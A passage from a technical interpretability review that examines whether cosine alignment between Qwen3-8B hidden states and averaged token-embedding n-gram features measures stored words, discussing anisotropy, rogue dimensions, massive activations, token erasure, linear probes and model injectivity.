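Busigin and Pinter argue that the MLP doesn't look up a discrete stored word, because the match with the whole word improved smoothly, from 0.78 to 0.95, as they scaled the MLP's output from zero to its normal strength. This result doesn't rule out discrete retrieval. If an MLP selected a stored vector $v$ in an all-or-nothing way, the state after scaling would be $h + \alpha v$, and its cosine with the target would still change smoothly with $\alpha$. Testing how the MLP selects its output would require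 varying the input.

Their examples suggest that the store is not fully regular. The model treats "ad" + "vanced" almost exactly like the single token "advanced", but after "advance" + "d" it predicts continuations such as "raft", as if the "d" began a new word. Kaplan and colleagues likewise call the lexicon "soft", because the model may combine several vectors and retrieve a word at more than one layer.

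### Recovering words from single characters

Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness*, split whole questions into single characters before feeding them to the model. At each character and each layer, they multiplied the hidden state by the input embedding matrix and kept the five highest-scoring tokens. A layer's recovery score is the share of the question's normal tokens that appear anywhere among these candidates. The table shows the results for ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, with the highest score from any layer.

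| Model | Accuracy with normal tokens | Change with single characters (points) | Peak recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 96.8% | −3.5 | 96.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 95.6% | −2.3 | 53.8% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 88.6% | −35.8 | 69.9% |

Across four sets of questions, the peaks ranged from 51.1% to 96.8%. Pooling candidates from the whole question makes accidental matches more likely, but the scores fell only slightly when Yang and colleagues required each token to appear at its own characters. Gemma recovers most tokens in its early layers. Llama recovers about a quarter early on and most of the rest in its middle and late layers.

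The Qwen result is the most relevant to Qwen3-8B. Qwen2.5-7B also has untied embeddings, so shared weights can't explain why its input embeddings can be used to decode its hidden states. Its early recovery was stronger than that of the smaller Qwen2.5 models, which tie their embeddings. This is good evidence that input embeddings and hidden states are compatible in a close relative of the model that Qu and colleagues tested. But recovery was far from complete, peaking at 86% for tokens of two characters and only 39% for tokens of five or more. Of the three models with the lowest recovery, Qwen2.5-7B lost the least accuracy, so it presumably also represents words in ways that the input embeddings do not capture.

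In the first of two causal tests, Yang and colleagues removed the component along a word's row of the output matrix from the hidden states at that word's characters, starting at a chosen layer and continuing through all later ones. Accuracy dropped sharply when the removal began in early layers but hardly at all when it began in late ones, which suggests that the model uses the word early. In Gemma, which ties its input and output embeddings, the removed direction is also the one used to compute the recovery score. The two directions differ in Qwen2.5-7B, so the test there does not show that the model uses the component that matches the input embedding.

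The second test blocked attention between characters of the same word. Blocking it in the first five layers lowered recovery in all three models. In one example, Yang and colleagues blocked it only within "France" in a question about the country's capital. The probability of "Paris" fell from 0.9998 to 0.18, and "Rome", "Berlin" and "Madrid" became likely alternatives. The model still retained the information that the question was about a capital but had lost most of the information about which country.

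### An assembled word is not an average of its pieces

The main objection to the argument is that none of these studies uses an average of input embeddings to detect an assembled word. Kaplan and colleagues compare the hidden state at "ts" with the embedding of "cats", whereas the n-gram feature at that position is the midpoint between the embeddings of "ca" and "ts". The three tokens have separate rows in the embedding matrix, and the midpoint of two rows need not be near the third.

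If a word's embedding doesn't align with the embeddings of its tokens, successfully assembling the word would lower the score. Suppose the embeddings of "ca", "ts" and "cats" have length one and are perpendicular to each other, and the hidden state at "ts" starts as the embedding of "ts". Its cosine with the two-token feature is 0.71. If the model recognizes the word and adds the embedding of "cats" at the same length, the cosine falls to 0.50. At three times that length, it falls to 0.22.

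The layer results also suggest that the alignment reflects stored local patterns. Kaplan and colleagues could read the most split words at layer 15 of Llama2-7B. In Qwen3-8B, the position-dependent part of the alignment is less than half as large at layer 15 as at layer 2. These results are compatible, since the models differ and a word's embedding can be the closest match even at a low cosine. But if the score measured assembled words, we would not expect it to fall this much while the words became easier to read.

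Kaplan and colleagues directly compared averages with assembled states. They added multi-token words to Llama2-7B's vocabulary as single tokens, which required new input and output vectors for each word. They derived these vectors either from the assembled hidden state or by averaging the vectors of the pieces, then briefly trained a correction in the same way for both versions. On Wikipedia text, the model correctly predicted 17.1% of the new words with assembled vectors and 7.1% with averages. On Arabic text, the figures were 40.2% and 11.7%, and accuracy over all words dropped from 53.5% to 21.1% with averages. The experiment doesn't isolate the n-gram feature because it averages output vectors as well as input embeddings, but the results are hard to reconcile with the idea that an average is a good substitute for the assembled state.

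Defenders of the argument can reply that the average of a word's pieces needs to match the whole word's embedding only partly. Kaplan and colleagues repeated their split-word test with plain cosine similarity to the whole word's input embedding and got almost the same curve across layers. An untrained cosine can therefore detect assembled words when it uses the right comparison vector. How well the n-gram feature does so depends on how close the average of the pieces is to that vector. "Eating" probably has an embedding somewhat like that of "eat", and any such overlap would let the feature pick up part of the assembled word. One could measure the overlap from the embedding matrix alone by comparing the row for each word that has its own token with the average of the rows for its pieces.

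When Qu and colleagues built the features from Engram's normalized tokens, so that variants such as "Apple" and "apple" shared one embedding, Qwen3-1.7B with their module scored 1.28 points lower on average across six benchmarks. They infer that the module relies on the structure of the original embeddings. But normalization also changes the current token's embedding, so the drop doesn't show that the average embedding represents a pattern of several tokens.

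A better reply is that the cosine might detect the pieces of a word before the MLPs have combined them, though this means giving up the claim that it measures finished words. Busigin and Pinter's results suggest that assembly in Qwen3-8B is under way at layer 2. If so, attention is bringing information about earlier pieces into the last position at that layer. In Llama2-7B, the three attention heads that mattered most wrote vectors with a mean cosine of 0.053 to the whole word's embedding, which is small but about three times the typical chance value at that width. This reply also explains the drop by layer 15, because models seem to discard information about the pieces once they have assembled the word.

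This reply weakens the claim that the patterns are stored, because attention can access the pieces of a nonword as easily as those of a real word, and their average is just as well defined. Kaplan and colleagues' nonwords would be a suitable test because they are built from the same tokens as real words. If the cosine reflects stored patterns, the position-dependent part of the alignment should be higher at the end of real words than at the end of nonwords, and the difference should appear over the same layers where their classifier begins to distinguish the two.

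## The case that the cosine reflects the shape of the vector space

The vectors of a language model often point partly in the same direction, so two of them can have a high cosine without sharing a token, topic or phrase. The argument from stored patterns relies on a higher cosine being a sign of shared content. Before attributing a score to lexical structure, we therefore need to know how much of it the geometry would produce anyway.

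### Anisotropy and the random baseline

Suppose every vector in a model is the sum of a shared part of length 3 and an independent part of length 1, and that the independent parts are perpendicular to the shared part and to each other. The dot product of any two vectors is then 9, and each vector has length $\sqrt{10}$, so

$$\cos(u,v) = \frac{9}{\sqrt{10}\,\sqrt{10}} = 0.9$$

Two unrelated vectors would look nearly identical, with a cosine of 0.9. If the parts they don't share had a cosine of $\rho$ instead of 0, the overall cosine would be $(9+\rho)/10$. Going from no relation to a perfect match would therefore raise it by only 0.1.

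Ethayarajh measured anisotropy as the average cosine between the hidden states of random words from different contexts. In GPT-2 it was about 0.6 in layers 2 to 8 and close to 1 in the last layer. He therefore estimated a separate baseline for each layer:

$$\text{Baseline}(f_l) = \mathbb{E}_{x,y}\left[\cos\left(f_l(x), f_l(y)\right)\right]$$

Here $x$ and $y$ are random word occurrences from the corpus, and $f_l(x)$ is the hidden state of $x$ after layer $l$. He subtracted this baseline from measures such as self-similarity, the average cosine between hidden states of the same word in different contexts. A self-similarity of 0.95 would suggest that context hardly affects a word's hidden state if the baseline were 0. If the baseline were 0.99, it would suggest the opposite, because the word's hidden states would be less similar to each other than those of two random words.

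The random-token control in the Qwen3-8B test follows the same reasoning: find out what unrelated vectors score, then look at the excess. Subtraction only removes the offset, though. In the example above, a relation of strength $\rho$ still shows up as just $\rho/10$ after the baseline of 0.9 is gone. Park, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *Code-Switching Reveals Language Anchoring in Multilingual LLMs*, therefore also divide by the range that remains:

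$$\tilde{s} = \frac{s-\mu}{1-\mu}$$

The rescaled score $(s-\mu)/(1-\mu)$ equals exactly $\rho$ when $s=(9+\rho)/10$ and the baseline $\mu$ is 0.9. However, the divisor becomes tiny when $\mu$ is close to 1. Park and colleagues went back to raw scores for their layer-by-layer plots because rescaled scores can exaggerate differences in the lower layers.

Newer models also have high baselines. Park and colleagues found baselines above 0.90 in several Qwen-family models, although they first averaged over the tokens of each question, which tends to raise the figure, as shown below. *Rethinking Pivot Programming Languages in Code Language Models* (2026) compared the vectors of random pairs in three code models. Even at the layer where the average cosine was lowest, it was 0.74 in CodeLlama, 0.84 in Qwen2.5-Coder and 0.94 in StarEncoder.

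*A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures* (Holmström, Bollmann and Kuhlmann, 2026) ran 21 models on the same sentences in ten languages and reports the mean cosine of 5,000 random pairs of hidden states at each layer. The closest match to the model in question is Qwen3-8B-Base, the version of Qwen3-8B before instruction tuning, whose mean was 0.99 at layer 14. In the Qwen3 family, the mean cosine rises quickly over the first layers, stays high through the middle and drops sharply in the last two.

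They also subtracted the mean hidden state and found that, at layer 14 of Qwen3-8B-Base, two of the 4,096 directions held at least 98% of the remaining variation. In the middle layers of the Qwen3 models, a linear probe given only such dominant directions identified a sentence's language no better than chance, while a probe given all the other directions was right at least 96% of the time. So the directions that most influence a raw similarity score can be nearly useless for telling inputs apart, at least by language.

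### Rogue dimensions

A shared direction can be spread over thousands of coordinates or sit in a handful of them. Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, separated the two cases by writing the cosine as a sum with one term per coordinate:

$$\cos(u,v) = \sum_{i=1}^{d} \frac{u_i v_i}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}$$

The average of the $i$-th term over random pairs is the contribution of coordinate $i$ to anisotropy. If all 768 coordinates of the models they studied contributed equally, each would supply 0.13% of the anisotropy. They sampled 500,000 pairs of tokens from Wikipedia articles and found that one to three "rogue dimensions" often supplied most of the anisotropy. The table gives their results for one late layer in each of four transformers and, for comparison, for GloVe, an older set of fixed word vectors with 300 coordinates.

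| Vectors | Mean cosine of random pairs | Share from the top coordinate | Variance in cosine explained by the other coordinates |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, layer 12 | 0.885 | 76.3% | 81.9% |
| BERT, layer 11 | 0.506 | 88.4% | 4.6% |
| RoBERTa, layer 12 | 0.745 | 66.3% | 56.6% |
| XLNet, layer 11 | 0.981 | 99.6% | 12.4% |
| GloVe | 0.104 | 10.5% | 98.7% |

For the last column, they removed the top coordinate, recomputed all the cosines and squared the correlation with the originals. This matters because subtracting a baseline doesn't correct for every rogue dimension. If the dimension's value is large but constant, it adds about the same amount to every cosine, and a baseline corrects for this. If the value also varies a lot, it determines which pairs look similar, and no baseline will correct that. In layer 11 of BERT, a single coordinate almost entirely determined which pairs scored high.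 GPT-2's last layer looks better in the table, but its explained variance falls from 81.9% to 23.2% when the top three coordinates are removed.

The early layers did not have this problem, which is mildly reassuring for scores at layer 2 but less so for scores at layer 15 of a 36-layer model.

The rogue dimensions responded mostly to trivial features, such as whether a token was a full stop or came first in the text. In the final layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, setting them to zero barely changed the models' predictions. Dimensions that the model hardly uses can therefore dominate a similarity score.

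Timkey and van Schijndel tried four corrections:

- centring, which subtracts the mean vector
- standardising, which also divides each coordinate by its standard deviation
- subtracting the mean and removing the few directions of greatest variance
- replacing the values in each vector by their ranks

They judged each method by how well the resulting similarities matched human ratings of word pairs. Standardising was the most reliable, and improved on the raw cosine everywhere except in BERT's early layers. Centring was usually enough, but not in the last layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, where subtracting the mean left the rogue dimensions with very large variance.

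Qu and colleagues report raw cosines. They could easily centre the vectors by subtracting the layer's average hidden state from each hidden state and the average n-gram feature from each feature. Standardising needs more care because the hidden state is a sum that includes the current token's embedding, which the n-gram feature also contains. Dividing the hidden states and the features by their own standard deviations would scale the two copies of that embedding differently. Using the hidden states' standard deviations for both avoids this.

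Whether Qwen3 should have rogue dimensions depends partly on where they come from. Luo, Kulmizev and Mao (2021), in *Positional Artefacts Propagate Through Masked Language Model Embeddings*, traced those of BERT and RoBERTa to the position vectors that these models add to their token embeddings. In BERT, the same coordinate held the smallest value in 96.6% of hidden states, and it was also the extreme one in the vector for the first position. Setting the outliers to zero made both models' vector spaces close to isotropic. When Luo and colleagues trained RoBERTa from scratch without position vectors, no outliers appeared. However, that model had barely learned its task, with a perplexity of 354 against 4.3 for the normal one, and this alone might explain the missing outliers.

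Qwen3 adds no position vectors, so any outliers it has must come from another source. *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness* (2026) reports very large coordinates in the hidden states of every token in the related Qwen2.5 models, with magnitudes that grow with model size. Similar coordinates would be an obvious explanation for the mean cosine of 0.99 in Qwen3-8B-Base, and Timkey and van Schijndel's decomposition would quickly show whether that explanation is correct.

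### The first position

The best-known massive activations occur at the first token of a text. According to *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (2026), a few coordinates of its hidden state become very large, reaching about 400 in a one-billion-parameter Llama model, and the residual stream carries them nearly unchanged through the middle layers. The effect occurs in Llama, Qwen, DeepSeek and Mistral models. Qwen3 has no special start token, so the affected first token can be an ordinary word. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) shows that in Qwen3-4B the affected hidden state points in almost the same direction whatever the input and keeps that direction through the later layers.

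Even in the older models, the hidden states of first tokens pointed in nearly the same direction. Timkey and van Schijndel found that in layers 2 to 11 of GPT-2, the mean cosine between two tokens in first position was above 0.99, compared with 0.623 for tokens elsewhere.

This can ruin any measurement that averages hidden states before comparing them. Cárdenas Piepereit (2026), in *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models*, represented each word by the average of its tokens' hidden states and got a cosine of about 1.000 for almost any pair, including random ones. He traced the problem to a single early token and fixed it by leaving out the first position. For example, if two inputs of three tokens each share the same first hidden state, of length 100, and the other four hidden states have length 1 and are perpendicular to it and to each other,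 the cosine of the two averages is $10{,}000/10{,}002$, or 0.9998.

Massive activations affect the alignment test much less, because it averages cosines rather than vectors. A hidden state with norm 100 counts as one position out of $T$, like any other. Once the massive activations have appeared, they are much larger than the token's embedding, so the state's cosine with its own feature should be close to zero. In a text of 100 tokens, one such position would lower a mean of 0.312 by about 0.003. This would be a serious concern only in a sample of very short texts.

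The first token may also affect the other positions indirectly. In *OrthoRank*, Shin, Oh and Oh (2025) compared the normalized input vectors of the first token and later tokens at each layer of Llama-2-13B and Mistral-7B. After an early layer, the first token's vector hardly moved, while those of the next ten tokens gradually turned towards it. If Qwen3-8B behaves the same way, the first token's direction becomes part of what all the hidden states share. Leaving out the first position would not remove this shared direction, but centring would remove most of it.

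### Token frequency

A direction that the hidden states share raises their cosine with n-gram features only if the features share it too. The features are averages of token embeddings, so this depends on whether the embeddings also have common directions. The main reason to expect that they do is token frequency.

*Learning to Look at the Other Side* (2025) repeats an explanation from earlier research, which is that training to maximize likelihood pushes rare tokens in the negative direction of the hidden states. One can see this from a single training step. Let $h$ be the final hidden state, $w_v$ the output row of token $v$, $p_v$ the probability that the model gives to $v$, and $\eta$ the learning rate. If $v$ is not the correct next token, plain gradient descent changes its row by

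$$\Delta w_v = -\eta\, p_v\, h$$

The update to the correct token $y$ has the opposite sign, $+\eta(1-p_y)h$. A rare token is almost never the correct one, so nearly all its updates point away from the model's hidden states. If those hidden states share a direction, rare tokens drift together in the opposite direction, while common tokens are regularly pulled back toward the hidden states.

This mechanism acts on output rows. In a tied model such as Qwen3-4B, those rows are also the token embeddings. Since most of the vocabulary consists of rare tokens, the embeddings of randomly drawn tokens in such a model could even have a negative average cosine with late hidden states. In Qwen3-8B, which is untied, an input row receives a gradient only when its token occurs in the text, so the row for a very rare token may stay close to its random initial direction. The rows for common tokens have been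 updated far more often and could have acquired a shared direction that the rare ones lack.

Frequency is probably not the only cause of anisotropy. Holmström and colleagues list other proposed causes, including how self-attention works and a side effect of Adam, a standard training algorithm. They also cite work suggesting that much of the anisotropy is a shift common to all the vectors, and that subtracting the mean removes most of it. The cause matters little for the alignment test, provided that some tokens' embeddings point partly in a direction that hidden states share.

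### Why wider windows can score higher

Averaging makes any shared direction more prominent. Suppose each embedding is a shared part of length $c$ plus an independent part of length 1, with all the parts perpendicular. In an average of $n$ embeddings the shared part still has length $c$, because it is the same in each. The independent parts point in different directions and partly cancel, so their average has length only $1/\sqrt{n}$. The cosine of two averages that have no tokens in common is therefore

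$$\frac{c^2}{c^2 + 1/n}$$

Luisto reports a mean cosine of 0.27 between GPT-2's input embeddings, which corresponds to $c^2=0.37$. At that value, the cosine between unrelated features would be 0.43 for two-token features, 0.53 for three-token features and 0.79 for ten-token features.

The same thing happens between hidden states and features. Let a hidden state have a cosine of $q$ with the shared direction of the embeddings and contain nothing else that relates to the tokens in the window. Its cosine with the feature is

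$$q\,\frac{c}{\sqrt{c^2+1/n}}$$

For $q=0.3$ and the same $c$, this gives 0.16 for one token, 0.20 for two and 0.22 for three. The score rises by about 40% from one token to three, even though the hidden state carries no information about any of them. A higher score for a wider window is therefore not evidence that the model has combined more tokens.

Holmström and colleagues observed this sensitivity. One of their measures scores how often a hidden state's nearest neighbours come from other languages. Subtracting the mean vector changed this score by at most 0.010 for individual tokens, but by up to 0.127 for averages over whole sentences. The largest shifts in the sentence averages were in the most anisotropic models, including Qwen3-14B. The effect on n-gram features should be smaller because their windows are only two or three tokens long.

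A wider window also dilutes the current token, which has the opposite effect on alignment. A plot of alignment against window size would mix these two effects and would need a separate baseline for every size.

### Applying the argument to Qwen3-8B

If the alignment in Qwen3-8B were mostly a generic offset like the 0.9 in the first example, features made from random tokens would score nearly as well as the real ones. They score close to 0.01, which makes a large offset unlikely and rules out the simplest version of the geometric reading.

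It doesn't follow that the space is close to isotropic. The random-token control compares hidden states with embeddings, while the classic baselines compare hidden states with each other, and the two can give completely different answers for the same layer. Let $\bar h$ again be the average of the hidden states after rescaling each to length one, and $\bar g$ the same for a set of features. Unrelated pairs of hidden states have an expected cosine of $\|\bar h\|^2$. Hidden states and unrelated features have an expected cosine of

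$$\bar h\cdot\bar g = \|\bar h\|\,\|\bar g\|\cos\theta$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between the two averages. Holmström and colleagues' figure of 0.99 for layer 14 makes $\|\bar h\|$ about 0.995, which is almost as large as it can be. The random-token score at layer 15 can then be small only if the random features have little direction in common, or if their common direction is nearly perpendicular to that of the hidden states.

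Two sets of vectors can each be strongly anisotropic and still have a baseline cosine near zero between them. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (2026) reports an example from a Llama model, where the updates that a layer adds to the residual stream cluster in roughly 500 to 800 of its 4,096 dimensions. Yet the cosine between one layer's update for a token and the next layer's update for a different token averages −0.004.

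The shuffled features' scores are harder to explain under the lexical reading. They are about ten times those of the random tokens at layer 15 and about twelve times at layer 2, so the features of real text have a component along the hidden states' average direction that random tokens lack. Topic and repeated tokens could account for some of this. But if Qu and colleagues drew their random tokens uniformly from the vocabulary, a direction common to frequent tokens would produce the same result. Ethayarajh's baseline avoided this problem because he sampled word occurrences from a corpus, so common words appeared in proportion to their frequency. A random-token control that matched the token frequencies of real text would measure how much this direction contributes.

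This leaves the position-dependent part, which is 0.140 at layer 2 and 0.053 at layer 15. A constant offset cannot produce it, because it is a covariance and the averages have already dropped out, but a direction along which the vectors vary could. Suppose half the positions in a text have a frequent token and half a rare one, and a single coordinate reflects this difference, at 0.4 above or below its mean in the rescaled hidden states and 0.35 above or below it in the features. If the two deviations always have the same sign, that coordinate alone contributes $0.4\times0.35=0.14$. The entire gap at layer 2 would then reflect only whether a token is common, not which token it is. Real features average over two or three tokens, so they would not agree this perfectly, but even a fraction of this contribution would matter.

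Timkey and van Schijndel's decomposition carries over directly. The contribution of coordinate $i$ to the position-dependent part is

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left(\hat h_{t,i}-\bar h_i\right)\left(\hat g_{t,i}-\bar g_i\right)$$

If a few of the 4,096 coordinates supply most of the sum, the alignment reflects some coarse property of tokens, but if the contributions are spread widely, token identity is the better explanation. A direction that encodes token frequency need not lie along any one axis, so one should repeat the calculation using the directions of greatest variance instead of the original coordinates.

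Anisotropy can also make a real relation look weaker than it is. If the hidden states at a layer have a mean cosine of 0.99 with each other, the average squared length of their deviations from $\bar h$ is 0.01. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the position-dependent part then cannot exceed $\sqrt{0.01}$, or 0.1, however closely the hidden states follow their tokens. A value of 0.053 is therefore large, at more than half this maximum. Some of the drop from layer 2 may come from the hidden states becoming more similar to each other.

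The ceiling is approximate because the 0.99 comes from the base model and from text in ten languages, and rounding alone allows a ceiling anywhere from about 0.07 to 0.12. If the ceiling holds for the texts that Qu and colleagues used, the covariance at layer 15 is more than half of the largest possible. That would be a surprisingly tight relation between a hidden state halfway through the model and an average of two or three input embeddings, which is a reason to measure both quantities on the same text before relying on either.

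## The case that a raw cosine misses most of the lexical information

Shared directions can give unrelated vectors a high cosine. Conversely, a hidden state can identify its tokens perfectly and still have a cosine near zero with their embeddings. If this is common, the small position-dependent part of 0.053 at layer 15 of Qwen3-8B is weak evidence about how much lexical information the layer holds.

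Later layers read the residual stream through learned matrices, so they can use a token's identity even if it is no longer encoded in the direction of the token's original embedding.

### A rotation example

Suppose a four-dimensional model has the embeddings $(1,0,0,0)$ for "el" and $(0,1,0,0)$ for "Tower". Its layers gradually turn the first axis towards the third and the second towards the fourth. After a turn by the angle $\theta$, the hidden states are

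$$h_{\text{el}} = (\cos\theta,\,0,\,\sin\theta,\,0), \qquad h_{\text{Tower}} = (0,\,\cos\theta,\,0,\,\sin\theta)$$

The cosine between each state and its own embedding is $\cos\theta$, which falls from 1 at 0 degrees to 0.5 at 60 degrees and 0 at 90 degrees. At 90 degrees, the right embedding scores no higher than the wrong one, so the alignment test would detect no alignment. But a linear probe that uses the third coordinate as the score for "el" and the fourth as the score for "Tower" is right every time.

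To rotate an embedding completely, a layer in a real transformer would have to delete the original as well as write the rotated copy. But the cosine can fall without any deletion, because hidden states usually grow longer with depth and large updates perpendicular to the embedding are enough to lower it. If these updates stay out of the directions that distinguish tokens, a probe can still identify the token perfectly.

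Feucht, Wallace and Bau (2025), in *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces*, found information in hidden states that is hard to detect from their raw geometry. They computed analogies such as Athens − Greece + China from the hidden states of Llama-2-7b and checked whether the nearest word was the right one, Beijing. Accuracy was 47% with raw hidden states and 80% after multiplying them by a fixed matrix. They built the matrix from the model's own weights by summing the maps that 80 attention heads use to copy word meanings. Keeping only 256 of its 4,096 dimensions did not reduce accuracy. Analogies about word forms, such as coding − code + dance = dancing, worked best with a different set of heads. So even within a single word, the useful directions depend on the property being tested.

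Split words are another example. The attention heads that matter most for reassembling them write vectors that barely align with the whole word's embedding. Yet Busigin and Pinter could predict whether the reassembly would succeed from one learned direction in an early layer of Llama2-7B. Among clear successes and clear failures, a random success scored higher than a random failure 94% of the time, compared with about 50% when the labels were shuffled. The direction also worked for new words in Wikipedia sentences (91%), but in deeper layers it did much worse on them than a direction fitted to words in context. The readable direction had evidently moved as context accumulated.

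### Token erasure at the ends of words and names

Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues (2024), in *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs*, used linear probes to find out which nearby tokens a hidden state reveals. They trained a separate probe for every layer of Llama-2-7b and Llama-3-8b and for every offset $i$ from −3 to +1. Each probe scores all vocabulary entries as candidates for the token at position $t+i$ and picks the highest:

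$$\hat{x}_{t+i} = \arg\max_v \left(W_i^l\, h_t^l\right)_v$$

The offset is 0 for the current token, −1 for the previous one and +1 for the next. The training text was a random sample of 428,000 tokens from the Pile, a large mixed collection of text. On unseen Pile text, accuracy for the current and previous tokens declined gradually through the layers of Llama-2-7b, while accuracy for the next token rose.

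They then tested the probes on the last tokens of names, using 5,063 factual prompts that Llama-2-7b completes correctly. In the early layers, both the current token and the previous one (such as "Wars" and "Star" in "Star Wars") quickly became harder to read from the hidden state. Feucht and colleagues call this effect erasure, and on the project page they describe the tokens as less recoverable around layer 10. The same happened at the last tokens of about 81,000 multi-token words from Wikipedia, and in Llama-3-8b.

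The effect is specific to the end of a multi-token item. The first and middle tokens of names did not show the same sharp drop, and for single-token names the probes identified the previous token almost every time. A shortage of names in the probes' training data is therefore unlikely to explain the drop, because it would have hurt the first and middle tokens too. Names and other text also appeared in the training sample at similar rates.

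Feucht and colleagues used erasure to score any sequence of tokens. The score averages how far the probability of the correct current or previous token falls between layers 1 and 9, and drops for tokens outside the sequence lower it. For example, "dram" + "atic" scored 0.58 in one passage. But when they used the score to divide 500 Wikipedia articles into likely vocabulary items, 44.9% of the sequences they kept for Llama-2-7b were multi-token words or names, and the method recovered 1.6% of the multi-token words in the text. For Llama-3-8b, about 5% of the sequences were words or names, although many others were set phrases or pieces of code. The drop is clear on average, but it does not reliably show that a particular sequence is stored as a word.

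It is also unclear whether the layers remove information about the tokens or move it to directions that the probe does not use. Each probe has one matrix for all kinds of text. If a model stores "Star" differently at the end of a film title than in a sentence about astronomy, a matrix fitted mostly to ordinary text will fail on the title even though the information is still there.

Erasure limits the case against the cosine. At the ends of names, a low cosine would be consistent with probe results showing that the tokens are hard to read. Qu and colleagues expect their n-gram features to be most useful at these same positions.

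### Later measurements by depth

In ordinary text, the previous token can stay readable until very late in the network. *Which State Should Prediction Read?* (2026) reports that a previous-token probe on a 12-layer transformer had a loss of 2.16 at layer 10, which corresponds to a typical probability of about 12% for the correct token. The loss rose to 3.98 at layer 12, or about 2%. In a related model with separate layers for storing the context and for making the prediction, the loss was still 2.03 at the top storage layer. This suggests that the previous token becomes harder to read in the ordinary transformer's last layers because the same vector has to turn into a prediction.

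Rizwan, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models*, trained probes for the current token that are unusually close to the alignment test. Their probe first transforms the hidden state and then compares the result with every row $e_v$ of the input embedding matrix:

$$z_t^l = W^l h_t^l + b^l, \qquad s_{t,v}^l = \cos\left(z_t^l,\, e_v\right)$$

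If $W^l$ is the identity matrix and $b^l$ is zero, $s$ is the raw cosine between a hidden state and a token embedding. The probe therefore adds only a learned linear map, which is what is needed to undo the rotation in the first example.

Even with this map, accuracy in reading token identity was high in the earliest layers, fell to its lowest around the middle, partly recovered, and fell again near the output. Rizwan and colleagues place the low-accuracy range at roughly 40–60% of a model's depth. In a 36-layer model such as Qwen3-8B, that would be layers 14 to 22, so layer 15 would be near the start of the range. Alignment may therefore drop between layers 2 and 15 partly because token identity really is harder to read at layer 15.

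The same study tested how far shared words influence similarity. Each test case is a triplet of an anchor sentence $a$, a paraphrase $p$ and a distractor $d$ that reuses the anchor's words with a different meaning. The anchor might be "The dog chased the cat", the paraphrase "A hound ran after a kitten" and the distractor "The cat chased the dog". A layer passes if the anchor and paraphrase are closer to each other than either is to the distractor:

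$$D(a,p) < \min\{D(a,d),\, D(p,d)\}$$

Here $D$ is the distance between two sentence vectors after rescaling each to length one. A sentence vector is either the average of the hidden states or the last hidden state. Since $D^2 = 2 - 2\cos$ for unit vectors, the test amounts to comparing cosines.

Errors from shared words occurred at every depth in the Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3 models and were most common in the same middle layers where token identity was hardest to read. Two models trained to compare meanings, one of them Qwen3-Embedding-8B, passed almost every triplet when only a name or other entity changed, but did poorly when the change was to an attribute, such as colour, or to who did what to whom.

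Shared words have the most influence in the layers where the probe has the most trouble identifying words. This is possible because the probe has to pick one token out of a whole vocabulary, while two sentences can end up close together without revealing any exact token. Also, if a layer rotates all its hidden states, their cosines with the input embeddings change but the cosines between them don't. A layer can therefore remain highly sensitive to shared words while its alignment with the embeddings falls.

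Li and Subramani (2025), in *Model Internal Sleuthing*, tested a slightly different property in 25 models. Their probes identify a word's lexeme, its dictionary form, so "walk" and "walked" count as the same. For words with several tokens, they used the last token's hidden state. The table shows linear probes' accuracy on English text for five of the models.

| Model | 0% depth | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
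|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 84.0% | 73.7% | 67.1% | 61.8% | 53.0% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 98.0% | 92.8% | 86.5% | 82.9% | 77.2% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 94.4% | 81.7% | 69.4% | 79.2% | 72.8% |
| Llama-3-8B | 86.4% | 79.4% | 79.6% | 81.6% | 74.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 91.6% | 95.2% | 76.9% | 80.8% | 78.1% |

Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-2B dip in the middle and partly recover, as in the results of Rizwan and colleagues. GPT-2 Small and Pythia decline steadily. The early rise in Qwen2.5-7B may come from split words, whose last token alone often doesn't determine the lexeme. But the dip is shallow, and halfway through the model a linear probe can still identify the lexeme about three times out of four.

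Li and Subramani found that a few directions accounted for almost all of the variance in the middle layers of the Qwen2.5, GPT-2 and Pythia models, as Holmström and colleagues did in Qwen3-8B-Base. Even so, a linear probe in the middle of Qwen2.5-1.5B identified a word's inflection, such as past tense or plural, with 95.9% accuracy.

They also found a problem with averaging token embeddings, which is how n-gram features are built. Using input embeddings alone, they tried analogies such as king − man + woman. In every model, the expected word ranked much higher when they used a word's own embedding than when they averaged the embeddings of its pieces. So the cosine in the alignment test may miss lexical information because the layers have moved it, or because the average pointed in the wrong direction from the start.

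### Recovering the input from hidden states

All these probes measure how easily one can read a token. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, addressed the more basic question of whether the information is there at all. They proved that two different prompts $s$ and $s'$ almost surely give different hidden states at their last tokens:

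$$s \neq s' \;\Rightarrow\; r(s;\theta_T) \neq r(s';\theta_T)$$

Here $r$ is the final hidden state at the last position and $\theta_T$ stands for the weights after $T$ training steps. "Almost surely" means with probability one over the random starting weights. The proof has four steps:

1. Take two prompts and consider the squared distance between their final states as a function of the weights. Each part of a standard transformer is real-analytic, a strong form of smoothness, so this function is too.
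2. A real-analytic function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume. To rule out the first case, it is enough to find one choice of weights that separates the prompts, for example by having an attention head copy the first token at which they differ.
3. Random starting weights therefore fall in the exceptional set with probability zero.
4. A step of gradient descent (with a step size below one) can stretch and bend the space of weights, but it can't move a set of positive volume into a set with no volume. Training therefore preserves the property.

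Nikolaou and colleagues also looked for exceptions in trained models. They compared the last-token states of 100,000 prompts, about five billion pairs, and found no two that coincided. The smallest distance between states in Llama-3.1-8B was 0.001 at the first layer and 0.620 at the last, both well above their collision threshold of 0.000001.

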